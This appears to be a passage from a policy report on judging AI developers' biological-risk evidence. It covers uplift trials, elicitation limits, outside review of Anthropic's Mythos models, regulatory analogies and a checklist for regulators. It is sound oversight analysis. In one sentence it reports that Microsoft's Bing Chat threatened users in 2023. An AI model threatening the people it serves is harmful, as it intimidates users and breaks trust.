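They also suspected weak elicitation in a test of designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours. The model could use tools for up to two hours and had access to a specialised processor and a limit of one million tokens. The researchers priced the tokens at $50 and scientists' pay in this field at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Pay and tokens alone would give a ratio of 6 to 15, so the estimate presumably also counts the processor.

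Equal spending is a reasonable way to compare a model with a person, but it isn't the right way to test how dangerous the model is. CB-2 concerns well-funded teams, which could easily spend $5,000 on a problem if that produced a better answer than $50. The researchers asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with more computing or to justify the $50 limit. A graph of score against spending would be more informative than any single score. If the score stopped improving after $20, the limit wouldn't matter, but if it was still rising at $50, the test would have understated what an attacker could achieve.

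The researchers' strongest complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to assess other dangers, such as the model acting on its own. They wanted an outside assessor to see all the private data behind the decision on biological risk, ask follow-up questions and publish conclusions. They cited SecureBio's earlier review as an example to follow.

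The researchers used only public evidence, so their agreement adds little assurance. They could check whether the conclusion followed from Anthropic's description, but not whether that description was complete. Their criticisms are more useful, because a weakness such as a three-person panel remains regardless of what the private files contain.

### Comparing the arrangements

The table compares four ways of checking a developer's evidence.

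| Who checks | Access | Independence | Expertise | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tester | The model, usually with the developer's consent | No income from developers, but may need their cooperation | Can use intelligence on attackers; often buys in biological tests | The British and American testers can't block a release |
| Paid auditor, as in Illinois from 2028 | Unredacted documents | The developer chooses and pays the auditor | Compliance, with biology only if the auditor hires it | The state can fine the developer |
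| Invited reviewer, such as SecureBio or METR | Whatever the developer agrees to share | The developer chooses the reviewer and may control publication | Often the best available | Can only publish criticism |
| Reader of public documents, as with Mythos 5.1 | Published evidence only | Needs nothing from the developer | Varies | Can only publish criticism |

The people who are freest to criticise a developer see the least evidence, and those who see more usually need something from the developer. The EU's AI Office is the closest to an exception, because it can demand access to a model and order a company to reduce a risk. But it buys some of its biological expertise from outside, and it may receive the full report only after a model is on sale.

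A reviewer's lack of power matters less than the table might suggest, because someone who has power can use the reviewer's findings. If a reviewer publishes evidence that a company miscounted its results, a state attorney general could use it to argue that the company's safety claims were misleading. Lack of access is harder to make up for, because a regulator can't punish a company for a weakness that nobody outside the company knows about.

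One solution is for a public body to choose the reviewer, pay them with money collected from all large developers, and require each company to open its files to them. The reviewer would then have access without having to please the company. This would cost little compared with training a frontier model. The strongest objection is that the public body could choose lenient reviewers if the government wanted fast releases, or harsh ones if it disliked a company. Publishing the reviewers' names, terms and conclusions would make either bias easier to spot. A payment system can't quickly fix the shortage of specialists.

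Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) makes a less far-reaching proposal, that the law should require developers to engage external evaluators and disclose results. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this, including who should pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence. The plan's success will depend largely on how these questions are settled. An embedded evaluator could notice that filters weren't running, which someone reviewing documents would probably miss. But an evaluator who works beside the staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and may hesitate to publish something that would hurt colleagues.

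Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so as of August 2026, according to The Next Web. This power doesn't constrain the company until the trust uses it, and the close decision on Mythos 5 would have been a good occasion to do so.

### How much secrecy scrutiny can tolerate

Most of the flaws that METR and the Mythos 5.1 researchers found concerned the number of people asked, the wording of questions, the choice of answers and the model's computing budget, not dangerous biology. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these details, so developers could publish them for every biological test, along with both groups' scores and the confidence intervals, and still keep the tasks secret.

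Other questions require access to dangerous material, such as whether an expert panel was right to call a plan unworkable, or whether a harmless stand-in task resembles the real one. A small number of vetted specialists could read this material under confidentiality agreements and publish their verdict without their reasons. Readers would have to trust the specialists, but would no longer be relying only on the company that wanted to sell the model.

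Some outsiders could probably see such documents safely. Anthropic gives its unredacted safety roadmap to its board, the trust and every full-time employee. A biological risk report may well be more sensitive than a roadmap, and employees have more to lose than outsiders by leaking one. But a company could vet two or three outside virologists, just as it vets its own staff.

A reviewer with full access should also say whether the redactions were justified. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave its private evidence out of the public report, and Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redaction. A reviewer could publish how many of the redacted passages would help an attacker, how many would help a competitor and how many would do neither. This would give developers a reason to make fewer redactions of the last kind.

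## What standard of evidence policymakers should expect

A reviewer with full access can tell a government whether a company's evidence is sound, but the government still has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Researchers disagree about how much is enough, including some who agree about the biology.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects and argues against several statements about evidence and AI regulation. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter of California's two AI bills, and wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that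 governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks.

Casper and colleagues also discuss a more moderate version of the view. In the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers ask for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. They also call for model evaluations, incident reports and monitoring to produce more evidence. Casper and colleagues criticize the article for giving regulators no particular role in this work. Many supporters of evidence-based policy now want governments to help, for example by requiring companies to disclose more and by protecting outside researchers.

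Casper and colleagues mainly argue that waiting for evidence can prevent it from being produced. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. A government that wants proof of danger before it requires any testing may wait for years, because the proof would have to come from the tests.

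Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Limited knowledge can be a reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they found that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that contain several more.

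This is a good argument for cheap process rules but a weaker one for expensive ones. Casper and colleagues say that process rules usually burden companies much less than substantive ones, which is surely true of registering a model. But a duty to run a laboratory trial is also a process rule, and Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. Before imposing that duty, a government should have some reason to think the model might be dangerous, such as high scores on cheaper tests.

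Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it is factually weak. By the 1960s researchers could count the people smoking had killed, and the industry disputed that evidence. There are no publicly known AI-assisted biological attacks, so there is no comparable death count, and people who say the evidence is thin are often right, whatever their motives.

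Casper and colleagues also object that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of the 17 researchers behind it had ties to companies. The article was later updated with a general note that some of them had other affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

### What has changed since the sceptical review of 2024

Casper and Bommasani both helped write *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the sceptical paper from December 2024, so they could agree on how weak the biological evidence was and still disagree about what governments should do. Several other contributors worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI developers that regulation would affect.

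The paper reviewed four studies in which people used language models to plan attacks or gather information for them. The first did not compare the models with the internet. RAND and OpenAI did, and found no significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether it was significant. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies, so the studies were less independent than they looked.

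*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that biological harms from AI were "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". This was a stronger claim than such small studies justified. A more accurate conclusion would have been that nobody had shown or ruled out a meaningful uplift.

Evidence on written work has changed the most since then. Novices did far better on written biology problems with models than without them, and PhD-level biologists wrote significantly better protocols with Claude Mythos Preview. The conclusion has held up better in the laboratory, where Active Site found no significant uplift.

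According to the paper, there were also no known public experiments on models that write code for automated laboratories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes some that have appeared since. In three of them, a robot followed instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Researchers have also used specialised biological models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those viruses were viable. No published study describes designing and testing a new human pathogen this way.

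*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues from examples that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Such examples are a reason to worry, but they can't show how many people would succeed because of the guidance. Brent and McKelvey want better benchmarks built around the tasks an attacker would have to complete. Sceptics make a similar request for studies of the whole chain from an idea to a release, so the two sides agree on what research to do next.

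### The comparison with drug approval

Some people would like AI models to be regulated in a similar way to new medicines. A drug company generally has to show in controlled trials that a medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The company pays for the trials and gives the regulator the data, and it can't sell the medicine until the regulator is satisfied.

The main difficulty is that drug companies and AI developers want opposite results from their trials. A small trial makes a real effect hard to detect. This hurts a drug company, which has to show that its product has an effect, but helps an AI developer that wants to show that its model has no dangerous effect.

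In drug trials, a company that wants to show a new drug is no worse than an old one fixes in advance the largest acceptable difference, and the trial succeeds only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Applied to AI, this rule would require the upper end of the interval for uplift to be below a limit the regulator had already set. A small trial would make the limit harder for a company to meet, because small trials produce wide intervals. In Active Site's trial, the upper end of the interval for the difference in success rates was 6.9 percentage points, so the models of mid-2025 would have met a limit of ten points but not one of five.

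Some differences between drug trials and uplift trials of language models are harder to fix. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. One pointed out that patients in a control group usually can't get hold of an experimental drug, while anyone in an internet-only group can open a chatbot. Developers can also update a model during a trial without telling the researchers, whereas a pill stays the same. And because participants always know whether they are using a chatbot, no placebo can hide which group they are in, and their expectations may affect how well they do.

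Drug trials can also enroll the patients who would use the drug and measure whether they recover. Uplift trials can't enroll terrorists or let participants finish the real task, so even a perfect one would measure harm less directly than a drug trial usually measures recovery.

### The comparison with nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators can't run controlled trials of meltdowns, so they rely partly on calculation. Engineers list the ways an accident could happen, break each into component failures, and combine the failure rates. Suppose a reactor's main cooling system fails once in ten years, and each of two backups fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together about once in 100,000 years.

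The most useful lesson is that safeguards can fail together. If a flood that disables all three systems comes once in 10,000 years, the accident rate is about 11 times higher than it would be without such floods. Safeguards on AI models can also share a weakness. In Anthropic's contractor platforms, one setting switched off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the gap. A regulator should ask which single mistake could disable several safeguards at once.

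Nuclear safety experts are also suspicious of a clean record. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%. Similarly, the absence of AI-assisted biological attacks is reassuring only to the extent that there have been many opportunities for one.

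Nuclear risk assessment produces less reliable estimates when applied to biological misuse. Engineers can observe thousands of pumps and valves, but nobody knows how many attackers there are, and attackers look for the weakest point. This is why estimates of expected deaths from biological misuse can differ by a factor of 100. Developers also can't recall an open-weight model after release, whereas an operator can shut down a reactor. The nuclear method is therefore useful for finding the steps that most need testing, but its estimate of total risk is too uncertain to decide whether a model may go on sale.

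### A checklist for uplift evidence

Taken together, these comparisons and the weaknesses of past studies suggest eight things a regulator should ask for.

1. A named threat and population. The company should say who might misuse the model, for what, and when. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people often confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they will do after several years of practice. The same person warned that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule it out on the others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users. It suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions.

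2. Tests without safeguards, and a record of elicitation. Poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look weak. The record should include the exact version of the model, the tools it could use, the participants' training and the model's score when working alone. That last score matters because models alone often beat the novices who were using them in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The company should also keep the model unchanged during the trial. One interviewee's team found the same model refusing many more requests after an update.

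3. A fair control group. The company should state what the control group could use and how it checked. Suppose a model doubles success from 10% to 20%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's rate then rises to 12%, and the measured ratio falls from 2 to about 1.7. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest restricted laptops and an amnesty at the end of the study, so that people can admit to cheating without a penalty.

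4. Pre-registration and recorded forecasts. Pre-registration stops a company from choosing its endpoint after seeing the results. Forecasts stop everyone else from deciding afterwards that the result was obvious or unimportant. Before Active Site's results came out, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how various results would change their estimates of the danger. Regulators could go further and record which action they would take at each result.

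5. A confidence interval and the smallest effect the trial could detect. Without these, a reader can't distinguish a harmless model from an uninformative trial. The company should also compare the top of the interval with the regulator's limit. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total. For tasks as hard as Active Site's, detecting a doubling takes about 250 people in each group.

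6. Physical validation of written tests. Hong and colleagues call for this because their laboratory result was so different from what benchmarks had suggested. A company needn't repeat every written test in a laboratory. It could give the same people a written test and a harmless physical task and see whether the scores predict who succeeds. If they don't, the written test is poor evidence of practical ability. Such studies are still rare, as Romero-Severson and colleagues noted when they ran theirs.

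7. An expiry date. A result should lapse when a new model does clearly better on agreed tests, or after a fixed period such as a year. The fixed period matters even if the model doesn't change, because people get better at using it. One interviewee expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning.

8. Full data for a qualified reviewer. One interviewee said that developers' published accounts often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned an attack. Three of the 16 studies will probably never appear in public, for commercial or security reasons. A duty to show a reviewer the records also makes it more likely that they exist. Casper and colleagues quote common legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because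 an opposing lawyer might use the documents in court.

Few studies would meet all eight requirements. Active Site's study does well on most of them, but the models it tested are more than a year old, so it would fail the seventh if a company cited it as evidence about a 2026 model.

### Matching the standard to the decision

A regulator that demanded the whole checklist before every decision would rarely act. The amount of evidence a decision needs should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, as in the decision rule for false alarms and misses, and on whether anyone could correct the mistake later. The table shows one way to apply this.

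| Decision | Can anyone reverse it? | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Require documents, cheap tests or incident reports | Yes | A plausible account of the danger |
| Require a filter on a closed model | Yes, within days | Tests that fail to rule out a worrying uplift |
| Limit advanced biology features to vetted users | Yes, but researchers lose time | Signs of uplift in expert trials or validated written tests |
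| Keep a closed model off the market | Yes, at great cost | Strong evidence of large uplift that safeguards can't contain |
| Release a highly capable open-weight model | No | The developer rules out a worrying uplift and meets the whole checklist |

The burden of proof falls on different parties in the last two rows. A government that bans a product causes large and certain losses, so it should have to justify the ban. Publishing a model's parameters cannot be undone, and most of the people it might harm have no say, so the developer should have to show that publication is safe enough. If the evidence is too weak to prove either case, the developer should keep the parameters private and sell access to the model with safeguards.

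This standard is stricter on open models than a test of marginal risk would be. The developer could still argue that an equally capable model is already available to download, but it would need a study that compares the two models directly, with enough participants to support the claim.

A reversible safeguard can stay in place unnecessarily if no one reviews it. A company that adds a filter because of weak evidence of risk has little reason to run a trial that might show the filter was unnecessary, particularly if few customers complain. Regulators could set a review date for each safeguard they require. If a well-designed trial then found that the model gave users little additional help, the company could loosen the filter.

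### Objections from innovation, cost and scientific freedom

Industry usually objects that such demands would slow useful products and favour countries that don't impose them. This is a serious objection to a rule that stops every release until a laboratory trial is complete, but a much weaker one to a standard that lets companies sell closed models with safeguards while the evidence comes in. Companies also fear that the evidence will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. They are right in principle, but policymakers can also misread a result, which is one reason to insist on confidence intervals.

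A trial that OpenAI can easily afford could use up a start-up's budget. The start-up should be able to rely on a published trial of an older model, as NIST's draft guidance suggests, if its own model scores clearly lower than the older one on validated tests and has had no unusual biological training. This exemption is less useful for open-weight models, because users can train them further after release. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggest that organisations share libraries of tasks, so that each team doesn't have to design and test its own. The shared tasks would need to be replaced regularly, or developers would start training their models to do well on them.

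Some object, on grounds of scientific freedom, that evidence of uplift will be used to restrict scientists who have done nothing wrong. A higher standard of evidence can help these scientists as well as the public, because a company would have to show which restrictions reduce uplift and how many legitimate questions each one blocks. Developers can also reduce false alarms by deploying safeguards before they urgently need them and learning from customers' complaints, according to an article for METR.

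Researchers who evaluate models also need to be free to publish their findings. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended contracts that guarantee this, but a researcher who depends on a developer for access to a model may not be able to negotiate one. Regulators could refuse to accept evidence from any study whose sponsor had the power to suppress it. Reviewers could still remove dangerous details before publication.

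### Regular trials to check quicker tests

Luca Righetti wrote the METR article and was a senior author of both Active Site's trial and GovAI's risk estimate. He proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, and more often later. Companies would keep using benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show what the benchmark scores mean in practice. He also wants Active Site to expand, so he has a stake in the idea, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who runs the trials.

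Suppose a trial finds that a model that scores 60% on a benchmark adds little to novices' success in the laboratory. If the developer's next model scores 58%, the developer could reasonably argue that it probably adds little too. If the next model scores 80%, the earlier trial is no longer reliable evidence, and the developer should strengthen its safeguards until the next trial. After several trials, regulators could see whether models with higher scores help novices more.

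With trials of a practical size, researchers would be slow to detect a rise in uplift. If a trial has 250 people in each group, and 12% succeed with the model and 6% without it, the gap is six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 11. If the gap in the next trial is ten points, the increase could easily be chance. The measured gap would have to grow by about seven points between trials of this size before researchers could be confident that uplift had risen.

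People's skill with AI would also change between trials, so every trial could include a group that uses the same old model. If that group improves from one trial to the next, people have become better at using AI. If only the group with the new model improves, the model is probably responsible. An open-weight model would be best for the comparison group, because researchers can keep a copy that no company can change or withdraw.

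#### Who would pay

If each trial cost as much as Active Site's, two a year would cost about $3.8 million. Two trials a year with 500 people each might cost $12 million, or $2 million for each of six large developers. Righetti suggests that companies could pool the money or that government AI institutes could run the trials. If pooling were voluntary, each company would have a reason to let the others pay, and those that did pay would have some influence over the questions studied. A compulsory levy, spent by a public body, would avoid both problems.

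Righetti says that once a team has recruited participants, adding another model for them to use is straightforward. That is true in practical terms, but if every participant can use five models, the trial measures only their combined effect. To compare the models, the team would need a separate group for each one, and the cost would rise quickly.

#### When the proposal fails

Righetti accepts that his proposal works only if companies can partly reverse a release. It fails for open-weight models, because companies can't withdraw them in response to later results. It also fails if a few months of extra danger would be intolerable, or if the wait for the next trial is too long.

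Even with trials twice a year, regulators could wait more than a year for results on a new model. A model released just after one trial starts would not be tested until the next, six months later. If that trial lasts two months and takes another six to publish, as Active Site's did, the results arrive 14 months after the release. Sending preliminary results to regulators within a month would cut this to nine. Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting people and switch to new models as they appeared. It would give earlier warnings but cost more to run.

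Novice trials also leave out experts, who may matter most. Righetti thinks expert trials will be much harder to design and wants researchers to start piloting them now. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often release products in stages, which lets researchers compare people who have access with people still waiting. A company could admit qualified laboratories to a trusted-access programme in random order and compare their success at ordinary, legitimate work. This would measure expert uplift without recruiting anyone for an artificial task, although the laboratories would have to agree to share their results.

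Despite these limits, the proposal is worth adopting for closed models. It would cost the large developers little, and without it regulators will keep relying on benchmarks whose practical meaning nobody has checked. Developers should still build their safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because a good filter can take months to develop.

### The checklist applied to an invented submission

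Suppose a company asks a regulator to let it sell a new model without biological filters and later publish the model's parameters. It submits a trial in which 8 of 100 students completed harmless laboratory tasks with only the internet, and 13 of 100 completed them with the model. The company reports "no statistically significant uplift". The regulator had announced beforehand that it would be concerned about any gain of more than ten percentage points.

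| Item | What the company submits | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and population | Novices and a known agent; biology undergraduates | Nothing about trained biologists |
| Elicitation | Filters off; two hours of training; no score for the model alone | Skilled users might gain more |
| Control group | Internet without AI, but 15 people admit to using a chatbot | The true gap is probably larger than five points |
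| Pre-registration and forecasts | Endpoint registered; no forecasts | The company did not pick its endpoint afterwards |
| Interval and detectable effect | Neither | The regulator has to calculate both |
| Physical validation | Six weeks of laboratory work | Better evidence than a written test |
| Expiry date | None; the tested version is three months older than the final one | The result may not apply to the model on sale |
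| Data for a reviewer | A summary | Nobody outside can check the scoring |

The regulator can calculate the missing figures from the counts. The gap is five percentage points in the model group's favour, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to 13.5. The risk ratio is about 1.6 (interval 0.7 to 3.7). This trial had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 20%, by the approximation used for Active Site's trial, but would often have missed a smaller rise. If the 15 people who used a chatbot did as well as the model group, excluding them would widen the gap to about six points.

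The regulator can conclude that the model is unlikely to let a quarter of such students complete the tasks under these conditions. It can't conclude that the model gives no uplift, because the interval extends past the ten-point limit, or that the model is dangerous, because the interval also includes zero. The trial provides no evidence about experts or about how many people would attempt an attack.

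The regulator should therefore refuse the request to sell the model without filters, because the company hasn't ruled out the gain that the regulator said would concern it, and filters cost little and can be removed later. It should let the company sell the model with filters, because nothing in the submission would justify a ban. It should not let the company publish the parameters until the company has tested the final version, included trained biologists in the testing and let a reviewer examine its data.

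Whether the company could afford a trial that satisfies the regulator may depend on how much the model helps. If it gave these students no help, a trial with about 116 people in each group would have had an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-point gain, compared with the 100 the company tested. If the true gain is five points, the company would need about 590 in each group for the same chance of showing that the gain is below ten.
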